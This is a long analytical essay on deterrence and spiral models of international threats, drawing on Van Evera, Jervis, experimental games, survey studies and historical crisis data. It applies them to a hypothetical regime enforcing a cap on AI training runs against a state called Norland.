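Glaser's types describe what a state wants and fears. Van Evera's conditions in the MIT OpenCourseWare handout also cover how the target sees itself, how strong it is and what it is asking for.

Van Evera asks whether the target is an aggressor, with large aims beyond those it declares, and then whether it knows that it is one. An aggressor that knows its own aims will usually assume that others know them too, so it reads any concession as weakness. Van Evera considers threats safest against such a state, because it is only probing to find out whether anyone has guessed its plans. But he thinks appeasement may be safer with "neurotic Wilhelmine states" that forget each act of aggression as soon as they have committed it.

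If Norland's leaders invented their story about hospitals and ministries to hide a plan to dominate their neighbours, a firm warning shows them that the story has failed. But if they have repeated it for so long that they believe it, they will see the same warning as unprovoked malice.

Legitimacy has the same two sides, since standing firm against an illegitimate claim is more dangerous when the target sincerely believes in it. Norland might object that the cap protects the lead of members that already have the strongest models. If the objection is fair, the regime can let Norland train one larger model under inspection without implying that it would yield on anything else. But if Norland merely wants an exemption, the same concession implies that a state can get one by buying enough chips. Norland's leaders may feel equally wronged in either case.

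A target's strength matters because it affects why the target thinks it won. According to Van Evera, a strong state is more likely than a weak one to infer that others conceded because of its threats and not because its claim was just. Norland could easily think it had bullied the regime if it had its own chip factories and a large army, but hardly could if it imported every chip. The stronger Norland could also withstand sanctions for longer, so the state that is most dangerous to appease may be the hardest to threaten.

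The last condition is whether the thing demanded is cumulative, meaning that it helps the recipient take more. A state that receives cumulative resources may widen its aims, because "its ability to eat will grow with the eating". Permission for a larger training run would be cumulative if the resulting model helped Norland's engineers build the next one. Money, or access to a model running on another member's computers, would probably add less to Norland's power. The regime therefore has reason to choose its inducements carefully even if it is sure that Norland is only frightened, since a frightened state could become ambitious once it had the means.

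These conditions can conflict. Suppose Norland is strong, wants a larger training run and sincerely believes the cap is unfair. Its strength and what it wants make it dangerous to appease, but its sense of grievance makes it dangerous to refuse. Van Evera does not rank the conditions, so a regime can use them to decide what to investigate but not to calculate whether to appease or refuse.

### Jervis's four worlds

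A state's situation can make it behave like an aggressor whatever its motives. In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that how often this happens depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage and partly on whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Van Evera points out that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so he calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest is merely easier than usual.

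Crossing the two features gives Jervis's four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Security-seeking states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | There is a security dilemma, but states can often make themselves safe without endangering one another. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | There is no security dilemma, but aggression is possible. States get some warning of it. | Doubly stable. Security-seeking states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

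Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, the worst of his four. Governments believed that attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. Once war seemed likely, each had a strong incentive to mobilise and strike first. Yet he also argued that Europe would have been in the doubly stable world, the safest of the four, if its leaders had understood their military technology.

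He placed most of history in the world where offensive and defensive forces look alike but defence has the advantage. A heavily armed state there may only be insecure. If so, it would disarm if others conciliated it and respond in kind if they confronted it. But its neighbours can react slowly, and a security-seeking state can often stay safe with fewer arms than its likely adversary, which shows that it is not planning to attack. States have less time where attack has the advantage, even if offensive forces are easy to recognise. If the advantage is large enough, a security-seeking state may strike first because it thinks waiting is too dangerous.

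The four worlds differ in which states a threat will reach. In the doubly stable world, only a greedy state has much reason to build offensive weapons, so a penalty for building them will fall mainly on states that fit the deterrence model. In the doubly dangerous world, frightened states build these weapons too, so the penalty will also fall on them. In the inequality, an advantage for attack raises *S*, because a state without protection has more to lose. If offensive and defensive forces look alike, *h* is also hard to reduce, because a harmless state cannot easily show that it is harmless.

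Jervis conceded that many weapons are hard to classify. Anti-aircraft weapons seem defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected fortifications on Germany's western border to change the foreign policies of Central European countries, because those countries would see that France could no longer invade Germany. Still, most governments at the disarmament conferences between the world wars could agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly valuable to an attacker.

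States that face the same technology can also differ in how much danger they are in. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was politically stable and protected by the sea, so it could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions. Austria had strong powers all around it and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in other states' internal affairs. Norland would be in something like Austria's position if it had one large data centre. If it had spread its computers over fifty sites, it could worry less about a threat of sabotage.

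### Why AI is hard to inspect

Jervis was concerned with telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. With AI, outsiders first have the difficulty of telling military uses from civilian ones. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine this problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where limits are very hard to verify and verification is itself dangerous.

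Verification is hard because civilian and military AI can be almost identical. An algorithm that manages a company's supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of armed drones, so inspectors would need extensive access to code and internal systems to detect cheating. Because AI is becoming part of so many civilian and military activities, that access might also reveal trade secrets and military weaknesses. Closer inspection therefore gives even an honest state more reason to refuse.

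Nuclear technology has only half of this problem. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors must go inside. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, and inspecting one reveals little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is why states accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. For the same reason, they argue, a similar agency could not do this for the large general-purpose models on which other AI products depend.

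Space technology is closer to AI. In the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban anti-satellite weapons, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as a civilian craft but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that it was.

A cap on training runs limits their size whatever their purpose, so inspectors have to find out whether Norland's chips are training a new model or running old ones, not whether the model is military. That could still require access that exposes hospital records, government systems and the design of Norland's models. But if inspectors could measure how Norland was using the chips without reading what was on them, a cap might fall outside the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe refer to research on technical ways to limit disclosure, although they expect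 the security risks of transparency to outweigh its benefits.

Even a perfect inspection of this kind would show what Norland was doing but not why, because Norland could train exactly the same model whether it was greedy or frightened.

Governments can sometimes make a technology's military uses easier to distinguish from its civilian ones. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos so they could survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, though neither government had moved its missiles for that reason. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies deliberately make military AI easy to distinguish, for example by requiring it to use separate hardware or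 carry a verifiable digital watermark. A state that wanted only to be safe could then keep its AI visibly civilian.

Their proposal depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time, and they assume that the first to arrive will not gain a decisive advantage. In a note, they accept that no state would risk an agreement if a cheating state could quickly gain a large advantage or hide one for long. If their assumptions hold, AI resembles the world in which offensive and defensive forces look alike but defence has the advantage, and if not, it is closer to the doubly dangerous world.

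Leaders' beliefs may matter as much as whether the assumptions are true, as they did in 1914. Karl Mueller makes this point in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate the technology's military potential when its rival is insecure.

Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology. Outsiders find it harder to believe in a civilian purpose when private firms must serve the state's aims, or when civilian and military industries depend heavily on each other. Norland's story about hospitals would be more believable if the data centre belonged to a company that could refuse army requests. Kot tested the argument only on American export controls on China, and acknowledges that this limits how far it generalises.

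### Hidden, changing and divided motives

All of these schemes require a regime to know things about its target that it may be unable to find out. Greed and fear can lead to the same behaviour, even war. Some scholars argue that Germany wanted to expand in 1914 and provoked the First World War intentionally. Glaser replies that this would not refute the spiral model unless a critic also showed that insecurity was not what made Germany want war. A regime would likewise have to tell whether greed or fear was driving Norland, from outside and in the middle of a dispute.

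One shortcut is to ask whether a state has bought more than it needs for defence. In January 1939, when Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defensive reasons, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. But a Japanese spokesman had reasoned in much the same way about the United States in 1930, when it insisted on limiting Japan to 60 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers instead of 70. He said the Japanese would take this as an attempt to keep open the possibility of attacking them. Jervis, who gives both examples, warns that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states underestimate how much they menace others. Norland's surplus of chips could be misread in the same way, since it has more than its hospitals need but perhaps no more than its leaders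 think they need to be safe from the regime.

The categories also simplify real states. Glaser notes that greed and insecurity are matters of degree, and that two equally insecure states may need different treatment if one faces a minor threat to a vital interest and the other faces a major threat to a secondary one.

Even a correct judgement can go out of date. Jervis says that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors, and may change their own minds when new opportunities or dangers arise. So the regime cannot count on a satisfied Norland to remain satisfied. Likewise, Norland's leaders could trust every present member of the regime and still put *h* well above zero, because they do not know who will govern those countries in ten years.

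Perhaps the greatest simplification is to treat a state as having one set of motives. Both models usually explain a target's response by what its leaders learn from a threat or a concession. In Glaser's alternative explanation, the defender's policy changes the balance of power between factions inside the target. In the Soviet Union, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev and other moderates competed with opponents of reform. Pressure from abroad tends to help hard-liners because it supports their claim that the other side is hostile. Moderates can answer that the other side is only reacting to their own country's past aggressiveness, but Glaser doubts that they can sustain this argument for long unless the other side soon responds to their restraint.

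Norland's finance minister might oppose the training run because sanctions would ruin the country's banks, while the head of its security service wants the model almost regardless of the consequences. An enforcement threat would give both a new argument without changing either one's mind. The finance minister could point to the cost of the run, and the security chief could say that the regime had shown its true intentions. Norland would comply if the cabinet sided with the minister and speed up its work if it sided with the security chief.

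If the security chief's faction took over the government, the regime might conclude that it now faced a greedy state and should be firm. Glaser considered a similar possibility in Russia just after the Soviet collapse and found the question difficult. He thought a tougher American policy would probably backfire if Russian institutions were poor at evaluating other states' actions. In Norland, a cabinet that heard only from the security service might mistake even a narrow, conditional threat for the start of an attack.

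## What do experiments on threats show?

If the regime threatens Norland and Norland then speeds up its work, nobody can rerun the year without the threat to see what would have happened. Experimenters get closer to that comparison by putting many people in the same situation, varying the threat, and seeing how their choices differ. Some have used games played for money, and others have used surveys in which people read about an invented crisis and say how their country should respond.

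### Two trucks and one road

Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss ran a well-known early experiment on threats in 1960. Two players ran rival trucking companies, Acme and Bolt, and earned more the faster they delivered their goods. Each company had one truck, one starting point and one destination, according to PsyBlog's popular account, *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023). The short route for both trucks included a one-lane stretch where they could meet head-on. A longer route avoided that stretch but took longer, so the players did best by taking turns on the short one.

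In some pairs, neither player could threaten the other. In others, one or both players had a gate that could close the shared road to the other's truck. According to *The Face of Bargaining*, pairs with two gates had the most trouble reaching agreement, and pairs with one gate had somewhat less trouble. Only the pairs without gates earned as much as the game allowed.

Neither player was breaking a rule, so the game can't show whether a threat would stop someone from cheating. But it suggests that giving both sides the means to threaten can spoil a bargain that would have benefited both. That matters most if Norland can retaliate, for example by sabotaging the other members' data centres.

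### A fine that lowered cooperation

A later game came closer to enforcement, because one player could announce in advance a penalty if the other fell short of a demand. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, recruited 238 students in a University of Bonn lunch room. Each pair played once, anonymously and for real money.

Two players, an investor and a trustee, each started with 10 units. The investor could send the trustee any part of the 10, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The investor also requested an amount back, and the trustee then chose how much to return. If the investor sent all 10 and the trustee returned 20 of the resulting 30, both finished with 20. But a selfish trustee would return nothing, and an investor who expected that would send nothing.

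In the first experiment, 24 pairs played this basic version. In another 45 pairs, the investor could commit beforehand to fining the trustee 4 units for returning less than the requested amount. The fine cost the investor nothing, and the trustee knew whether the investor had chosen it.

| | No fine available | Investor declined to use the fine | Investor threatened the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairs** | 24 | 15 | 30 |
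| **Average amount sent** | 6.5 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| **Average amount returned** | 7.8 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| **Share of the tripled amount returned** | 40.6% | 47.6% | 30.3% |
| **Investor's average final holding** | 11.3 | 13.8 | 9.2 |

Investors who threatened the fine ended up with less than the 10 units they would have kept by sending nothing. A third of the trustees they threatened returned nothing, while every trustee returned something when the investor could have threatened the fine but chose not to.

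Investors chose whether to threaten, and those who did also sent less, which could explain part of the difference. Fehr and Rockenbach compared trustees while holding constant the amount sent and the amount requested, and still estimated that the threat reduced the amount returned by 4.56 units. The adjustment is fairly convincing because the trustees knew almost nothing else about the investors.

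Simply having the fine available did little harm. Across all 45 pairs with the fine, trustees returned about 8.2 units on average, slightly more than the 7.8 in the basic version. Much of the effect came from trustees rewarding investors who could have threatened them and chose not to. Norland might respond in the same way to a regime that had sanctions ready but left them out of its opening demand, which a regime with no sanctions could not do.

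The fine was also weak. A typical threatened trustee received about 20 units and was asked to return about 14, so returning nothing saved 14 units and cost only the 4-unit fine. The threat could annoy such a trustee but gave a selfish one little reason to comply in full. The experiment therefore shows that a weak threat can be worse than none, but a much heavier fine might have led trustees to return more, even if they resented it.

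### What made other punishments work

Punishment has the opposite effect in another kind of game, which Fehr and Simon Gächter used in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). Several players decide how much money to put into a common pot. Each contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off than keeping the money, so everyone is tempted to contribute nothing and benefit from what the others put in. When players can pay to fine those who contribute little, contributions rise, even among strangers.

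Fehr and Rockenbach think legitimacy explains the difference. Someone who pays to fine a free rider gives up money for a rule that helps the group, whereas investors in Fehr and Rockenbach's game used the fine to get money for themselves, sometimes more than a fair share.

The two games also differ in the number of players and who pays for the punishment, among other things, so comparing them can't prove that legitimacy was the cause. The investor game itself provides better evidence. Returning two-thirds of the tripled amount left both players with equal holdings, so Fehr and Rockenbach counted any larger request as an attempt to come out ahead. When investors asked for two-thirds or less, the threat lowered the share returned from 43 per cent to 35.2 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. When they asked for more, it lowered the share from 60.1 per cent to 22 per cent. These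 subgroups were small because only 45 pairs had the fine available.

If the same holds between states, Norland's reaction to a penalty will depend partly on how the enforcers benefit from the cap. The situation resembles the common-pot game if the cap binds every member and the penalties also hurt the enforcers, but it is more like an investor demanding an unfair share if the cap restricts Norland while the members with the strongest AI models keep their lead.

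Threateners may not learn from bad results. In a second experiment, Fehr and Rockenbach showed 50 new investors how trustees had responded with and without the fine. Thirty-four of them threatened it anyway, about the same proportion as before. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that most investors wanted to punish anyone who cheated them, and had not misjudged the threat's effect. *Trust and Trustworthiness Among CEOs* (Fehr and List, 2004) found that 60 per cent of chief executives and 80 per cent of students used the threat when they had it, although it substantially reduced their earnings. Members of an AI regime might likewise insist on a penalty because they think Norland deserves it, even after advisers have told them it will backfire.

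### Reactance and provocation

Psychologists use the term reactance for resistance to a threat because it is a threat. They theorize that people who feel someone is taking away their freedom to choose try to recover it, sometimes by doing what they were forbidden to do. Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman applied the idea to states in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023), arguing that a target may defy a threat because giving in would mean letting someone else decide. The inequality includes neither this motive nor anger.

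*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of reactance to health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. The results generally agreed with the theory but differed a good deal between studies, and depended partly on the participants' age and gender. A commanding health leaflet is very different from a threat of sanctions, so we can learn little from these studies about how strong reactance would be in a government.

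*Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment on a related reaction, "provocation", in which threats or force make a target more determined to resist. In February 2016, the researchers recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them read that China wanted to restrict American military access to the East China Sea. Each person then read one of five randomly assigned versions of what happened next and was asked how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

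| What respondents read | Share willing to use force |
|---|---|
| **No incident** | 40% |
| **China deliberately shoots down an American plane, killing the pilot** | 64% |
| **A Chinese plane makes dangerous close passes and almost hits an American one** | 46% |
| **The same passes end in a collision that kills the American pilot** | 58% |
| **An American plane crashes in a storm on a routine exercise, killing the pilot** | No detectable difference from no incident |

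The shooting made respondents more willing to fight, even though it led them to expect more American deaths. It also made them see China's intentions as more aggressive. This is a rise in *h*, so the spiral model could explain this part of the result.

Comparing the two versions with close passes separates the effect of provocation from that of fear. China's behaviour is almost the same in both, and whether there is a collision that kills the pilot depends only on luck. Respondents in the two groups had about the same views of Chinese intentions, but support for force was 12 percentage points higher after the collision. Willingness to bear economic losses was also higher, at 66 per cent compared with 58 per cent. Tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war seemed higher too, but those differences could have been due to chance. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might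 still infer something from a collision, for instance that the Chinese pilot had taken greater risks.

The accidental death in the storm did not harden respondents, which rules out the explanation that people wanted to fight on simply so that a death would not be wasted. Dafoe and colleagues instead point to honour, vengeance and reputation. After the shooting or the collision, respondents gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, but avoiding a potentially deadly conflict was still the most important consideration overall.

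The shooting changed answers six to ten times as much as relative military strength did. Half the respondents were told that the United States had a military advantage over China in the area, and the other half that it had a disadvantage. If a regime tried to restrain Norland by demonstrating superior power, the way it demonstrated that power might therefore matter more than the power itself.

China does not issue an ultimatum with a stated penalty in any version of the experiment. The experiment measures reactions to dangerous conduct and a death, so for an AI regime it is better evidence about sabotage that kills an engineer than about a warning that chips will be cut off. Dafoe and colleagues say they did not establish when harm makes a population more determined and when it makes people give in. They suspect from historical cases that harm provokes more when it is public, intentional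 and insulting, and less when the side that caused it apologises. Covert sabotage makes an apology difficult because the saboteur would first have to admit responsibility.

### Fear on both sides of the Pacific

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) studied fear in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, using matching survey experiments in China and the United States. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents.

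Scholars often recommend empathy as a remedy, so the three researchers also tested what happened when people took the other country's perspective. This changed which policies respondents preferred, but often towards escalation. In a separate paper, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon report three experiments in which the same exercise made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish. Someone who imagines how frightened a rival is may decide to reassure it or conclude that it is about to strike. In a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, Abbe (2026) also warns that perspective-taking has risks. An instruction to "see it from Norland's side" may therefore do little to help members who already disagree about whether to be firm.

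Several other supposed remedies also did poorly. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider one of four things that scholars expect to calm such fears:

- the difference between offensive and defensive weapons
- economic ties between the two countries
- nuclear weapons
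- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's

None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The finding about weapons is relevant to proposals to make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but it doesn't refute them. Bell and Quek asked people to think about distinguishability, whereas a government that could inspect separate military hardware would have new evidence.

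*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* reports a survey experiment in which a nationally representative sample of Americans considered a hypothetical dispute with China. The results support the view that power makes a challenger's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. In the inequality, greater power therefore raises both *q*, the chance of punishment for cheating, and *a*, the chance of punishment despite complying. The paper recommends that powerful states build a reputation for restraint, but an AI regime could not do this quickly in the middle of a crisis.

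The threatener may also misjudge the danger it faces. *The Damocles Delusion* describes experiments in China and the United States in which people who imagined leading the stronger country found a neighbour's weapons proliferation more threatening than people who imagined leading the weaker one did. If the result carries over to AI, the members with the most chips and the best AI models could be the quickest to see Norland's data centre as a danger.

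### From respondents to governments

Officials decide whether countries obey treaties, not students or survey volunteers. Officials have more experience, and many political scientists assume that they reason differently. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of results in which researchers had given the same experimental treatment to political elites and to the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how much the two groups differ.

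Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) recruited decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, for an experiment on costly signals, which are actions that a state unwilling to fight would be reluctant to take. A state might make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, or pay for military preparations. Both the politicians and the public saw a state as more resolved when it sent either kind of signal. This supports the deterrence model's claim that a threatener can raise *q*. But the politicians differed widely in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained this better than their military or political experience did. The same sanctions announcement could therefore convince one member of Norland's cabinet but not another.

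Deciding in a group does not seem to correct individual errors either. In three large experiments, Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues (2022) found groups just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, including the tendency to see intention behind other people's actions. Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025) found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, then changed their minds less when given new information. A cabinet in Norland might therefore take the regime seriously from the start, but then be hard to sway with either a sterner warning or a reassuring gesture.

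People may also be more likely to make threats when they are rushed. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer used a survey, Cold War documents and an experiment with time pressure to study which ideas come to people intuitively. They concluded that quick, unreflective thinking favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. This suggests that members who learned of a training run only hours before it began would be inclined to threaten first, though it doesn't show that the deterrence model is wrong about Norland.

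No survey or classroom game reproduces the position of a government with a great deal to lose. The average trustee in Bonn earned about seven euros. Americans who favoured force after reading about a dead pilot would not have to fight, and Chinese and American respondents who preferred escalation would not have to govern during it. Norland's leaders could be removed from office, defeated in a war or cut off from chips. Those risks might make them more cautious than a survey respondent, or more desperate. Most of these experiments also record a single decision, whereas sanctions work over months, during which anger may fade and costs build up.

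Averages can also hide opposite reactions like those of States A and B. Support for force rose overall after the shooting, but the attack may have made some people less willing to fight. To find out, a researcher would have to measure people's ambition and fear before making the threat, then compare how different kinds of people responded.

Even a strongly provoked public does not determine what its government will do. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, much as China does in the invented scenario. American commanders pressed for a retaliatory strike, but Kennedy refused and offered Khrushchev a deal that ended the crisis.

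## What does the record of threats between states show?

Political scientists have collected threats between states and counted how many worked. The success rates they found range from about a fifth to about three-fifths, and much of the difference comes from how they chose their cases.

### Why the record is hard to read

A successful threat is hard to identify in the record because the act it was meant to prevent never happens. If no state breaks the AI cap for ten years, the penalty may have deterred several states, or perhaps none wanted a larger training run. Michaels (2022), in *Deterrence and War Initiation Decisions*, warns against treating peace as proof that deterrence succeeded. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces could have overthrown the Cuban government but did not. American leaders feared that the Soviet Union might seize West Berlin in response, which is deterrence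 in the usual sense. But they also worried about world opinion, casualties and the difficulty of installing a new government in Havana, and these worries did not depend on anyone's threats. Historians know about these doubts only because detailed records of the deliberations survive.

Recorded threats tend to be aimed at states that are hard to deter. The political scientist James Fearon (2002) explains why in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*. He distinguishes general deterrence, which keeps a state from mounting a challenge at all, from immediate deterrence, a warning issued after a challenge has begun. He argues that a state that expects strong resistance usually doesn't mount a challenge. If it does so anyway, it probably wants its goal badly, and a further warning is unlikely to change its mind.

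An invented example shows how this affects the numbers. Ten states would gain 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 from a run above the cap, and the penalty for any of them is a loss of 100. As in the basic condition for deterrence, each state starts a run if its gain exceeds the expected penalty. The regime warns every state that starts, which makes punishment seem more likely, and each of those states then decides again.

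| | Regime with a weak reputation | Regime with a strong reputation |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance of punishment beforehand** | 15% | 75% |
| **States that start a run** | 9 | 3 |
| **Perceived chance after the warning** | 55% | 85% |
| **States that then stop** | 4 | 1 |
| **Success rate of warnings** | 44% | 33% |
| **States that break the cap in the end** | 5 | 2 |

The regime with the stronger reputation had restrained seven of the ten states before it needed to warn anyone. A researcher who studied only the warnings would miss those seven and think the regime with the weaker reputation was better at deterrence.

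In Fearon's model, leaders suffer for backing down, often because their domestic audience punishes them. This keeps half-hearted challengers out of crises and leaves the more determined ones. Fearon therefore expects a comparison of crises to show that the most credible warnings fail most often, even though making any single warning more credible would improve its chance of working.

He finds the pattern within the July 1914 crisis. Austria-Hungary expected Serbia to reject its ultimatum and fight, so Serbia's mobilisation was entirely believable and changed nothing. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought Russia about as likely to fight as to stay out. Russia's military preparations soon convinced him that it would fight, and he turned to making Russia look responsible for the war. He thought British intervention less likely, and German leaders kept some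 hope of British neutrality until Britain declared war. Yet when a clear warning from Edward Grey reached Berlin on the night of 29 July, Bethmann cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint. The cables came too late, but the least believable of the three threats came closest to working because Germany had not already allowed for it.

Selection can therefore explain why warnings fail so often even if threats are useful. But warnings would also fail often if they mainly frightened or angered their targets. A low success rate is therefore compatible with both the deterrence and spiral models, and selection does not show that general deterrence works.

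### Thirty-four successes or two

Fearon was trying to settle a dispute about extended deterrence, in which one state threatens to defend another. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had assembled 58 such crises and judged that the defender's threat succeeded in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined most of the same crises, accepted only 10 as real tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes.

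Huth and Russett defined success the same way as Lebow and Stein but used different evidence. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as troop movements and official statements. Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence, preferably from documents, that the challenger seriously meant to attack and the defender seriously meant to resist. They dropped Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961, for example, because they thought it was probably a bluff. Huth and Russett replied that their critics had no fixed rules to keep the outcome of each crisis from influencing how they judged intentions.

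Lebow and Stein explained the failures psychologically, arguing that leaders who feel a strong need to act tend to ignore warnings or react violently to them. Fearon attributes the failures to how Lebow and Stein selected their cases. He argues that by keeping only crises in which both sides' threats were credible, they kept the most determined challengers, whom warnings should seldom stop even if everyone reasons well. Ten cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

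The only success that Lebow and Stein considered solid was an American threat that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Huth and Russett objected that the case did not belong in the data, because the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid rather than use force. That makes the case more relevant to an AI regime, which would probably threaten sanctions before it threatened force.

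Crises can also end in bargains that are hard to classify as successes or failures of deterrence. A defender might threaten war and then press the small state it is protecting to give up some territory. The challenger has then gained from its threat without attacking. Huth and Russett counted large concessions made under threat as failures, while Lebow and Stein mostly asked whether the challenger would otherwise have attacked. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which introduced a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985, treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. The regime would have the same difficulty classifying the outcome if Norland responded to a warning by halving its planned run but still exceeding the cap.

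### Firmness and reciprocity

We can learn little about which model is right from success rates, but more from the conditions under which threats succeed. *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth 1988) compared successes and failures across 58 cases and found support for parts of both models. As the deterrence model predicts, threats worked better when the defender's forces could deny the attacker a quick victory, and worse when the defender had a record of backing down under pressure. But a record of refusing to compromise with the same adversary also made failure more likely, as the spiral model would suggest. Defenders did much better when they answered firmness with firmness and concessions with concessions.

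*Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) reports that Huth called his preferred strategy "firm-but-flexible". The defender refuses repeated demands but offers a compromise if the challenger will make one too, and never escalates further than the challenger has. This lets the challenger back down without humiliation. For example, the regime might respond to Norland's purchase of surplus chips by suspending further sales and offering to resume them once inspectors had seen the site. Seizing Norland's foreign assets at that stage would escalate further than Norland had.

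Russell Leng's studies of crisis bargaining support the same conclusion. *Influence Strategies, Success, and War* (Leng and Wheeler, 1979) classified states' behaviour in twenty serious disputes of the twentieth century as bullying, appeasing, reciprocating or trial and error. Reciprocating was the most effective way for a state to avoid both war and diplomatic defeat. In a later book on militarised crises, Leng again found that states that reciprocated were the most successful at reaching peaceful outcomes. Pure firmness and pure conciliation, the policies people usually draw from the deterrence and spiral models, both did worse.

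The order of moves seems to matter too. *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining* (Leng, 1993) reports that reciprocating worked better when a state showed its resolve before it offered to cooperate, and when it stated its intentions openly. Kennedy followed this order over Cuba in 1962. *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Levy, 2008), an account of the political scientist Alexander George's work, explains that Kennedy was quite willing to make concessions but thought he first had to correct any impression that he was weak. A regime that the target already considers resolute might have less need to begin by showing resolve, and more reason to worry about the fear this would cause.

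None of this proves that reciprocity produces peace, because states choose their strategies partly according to whom they are facing. A government may reciprocate with a rival it expects to be reasonable and bully one it expects to be hostile, which would make reciprocity look more effective than it is. The statistics are also less settled than a list of helpful conditions suggests. Signorino and Tarar (2006) modeled each side as anticipating the other's decisions and found that many conditions do not steadily raise or lower the chance of success. More military strength, for example, may help at first but do nothing or even do harm beyond a certain point.

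Reciprocity also depends on each side seeing correctly what the other has done. Much of its reputation comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or exploit one another. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won both. It began by cooperating and then copied the other program's last move. But if one tit-for-tat player mistakes another's cooperation for cheating, the two can go on punishing each other for offences that neither thinks it committed. When Wu and Axelrod later ran a tournament in which one move in a hundred went wrong, a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes let an apparent offence pass did best. Crescenzi and colleagues also quote Huth's own warning that matching an opponent's military escalation works poorly if the opponent is psychologically inclined to exaggerate provocation.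 A regime that could not see inside Norland's data centre would make more than one mistake in a hundred, so strict retaliation could be dangerous even if Norland wanted to cooperate.

### Demands to change course

Huth and Russett studied threats meant to prevent an attack. If states enforcing limits on AI discovered a training run already under way, they would instead need a compellent threat, which demands that the target change what it is doing. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) is the largest collection of such threats. It contains 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded a material change and threatened military force if the target refused. The target complied in full in 87 of them (41.4 per cent).

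That is lower than the success rates Sechser cites for deterrence, which are 59 per cent from Huth and 50 per cent from Vesna Danilovic's study of great powers. The difference fits the common belief that compellence is harder than deterrence. Sechser calls the comparison tentative, because states may issue the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

Some of his simplest comparisons are also the most surprising.

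| Circumstances of the threat | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger had the higher military spending** | 163 | 36.2% |
| **Challenger had the lower military spending** | 47 | 59.6% |
| **Only the challenger had nuclear weapons** | 33 | 18.2% |
| **Challenger had no such nuclear advantage** | 177 | 45.8% |
| **Challenger mobilised or displayed its forces** | 162 | 50.0% |
| **Challenger did not** | 48 | 12.5% |

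Targets complied much more often when states displayed force (last two rows). This favours the deterrence model, since displays of force should have been followed by less compliance if visible military pressure usually made targets resist more. However, states may have mobilised mainly over the matters they cared about most, and targets might have yielded to those states anyway.

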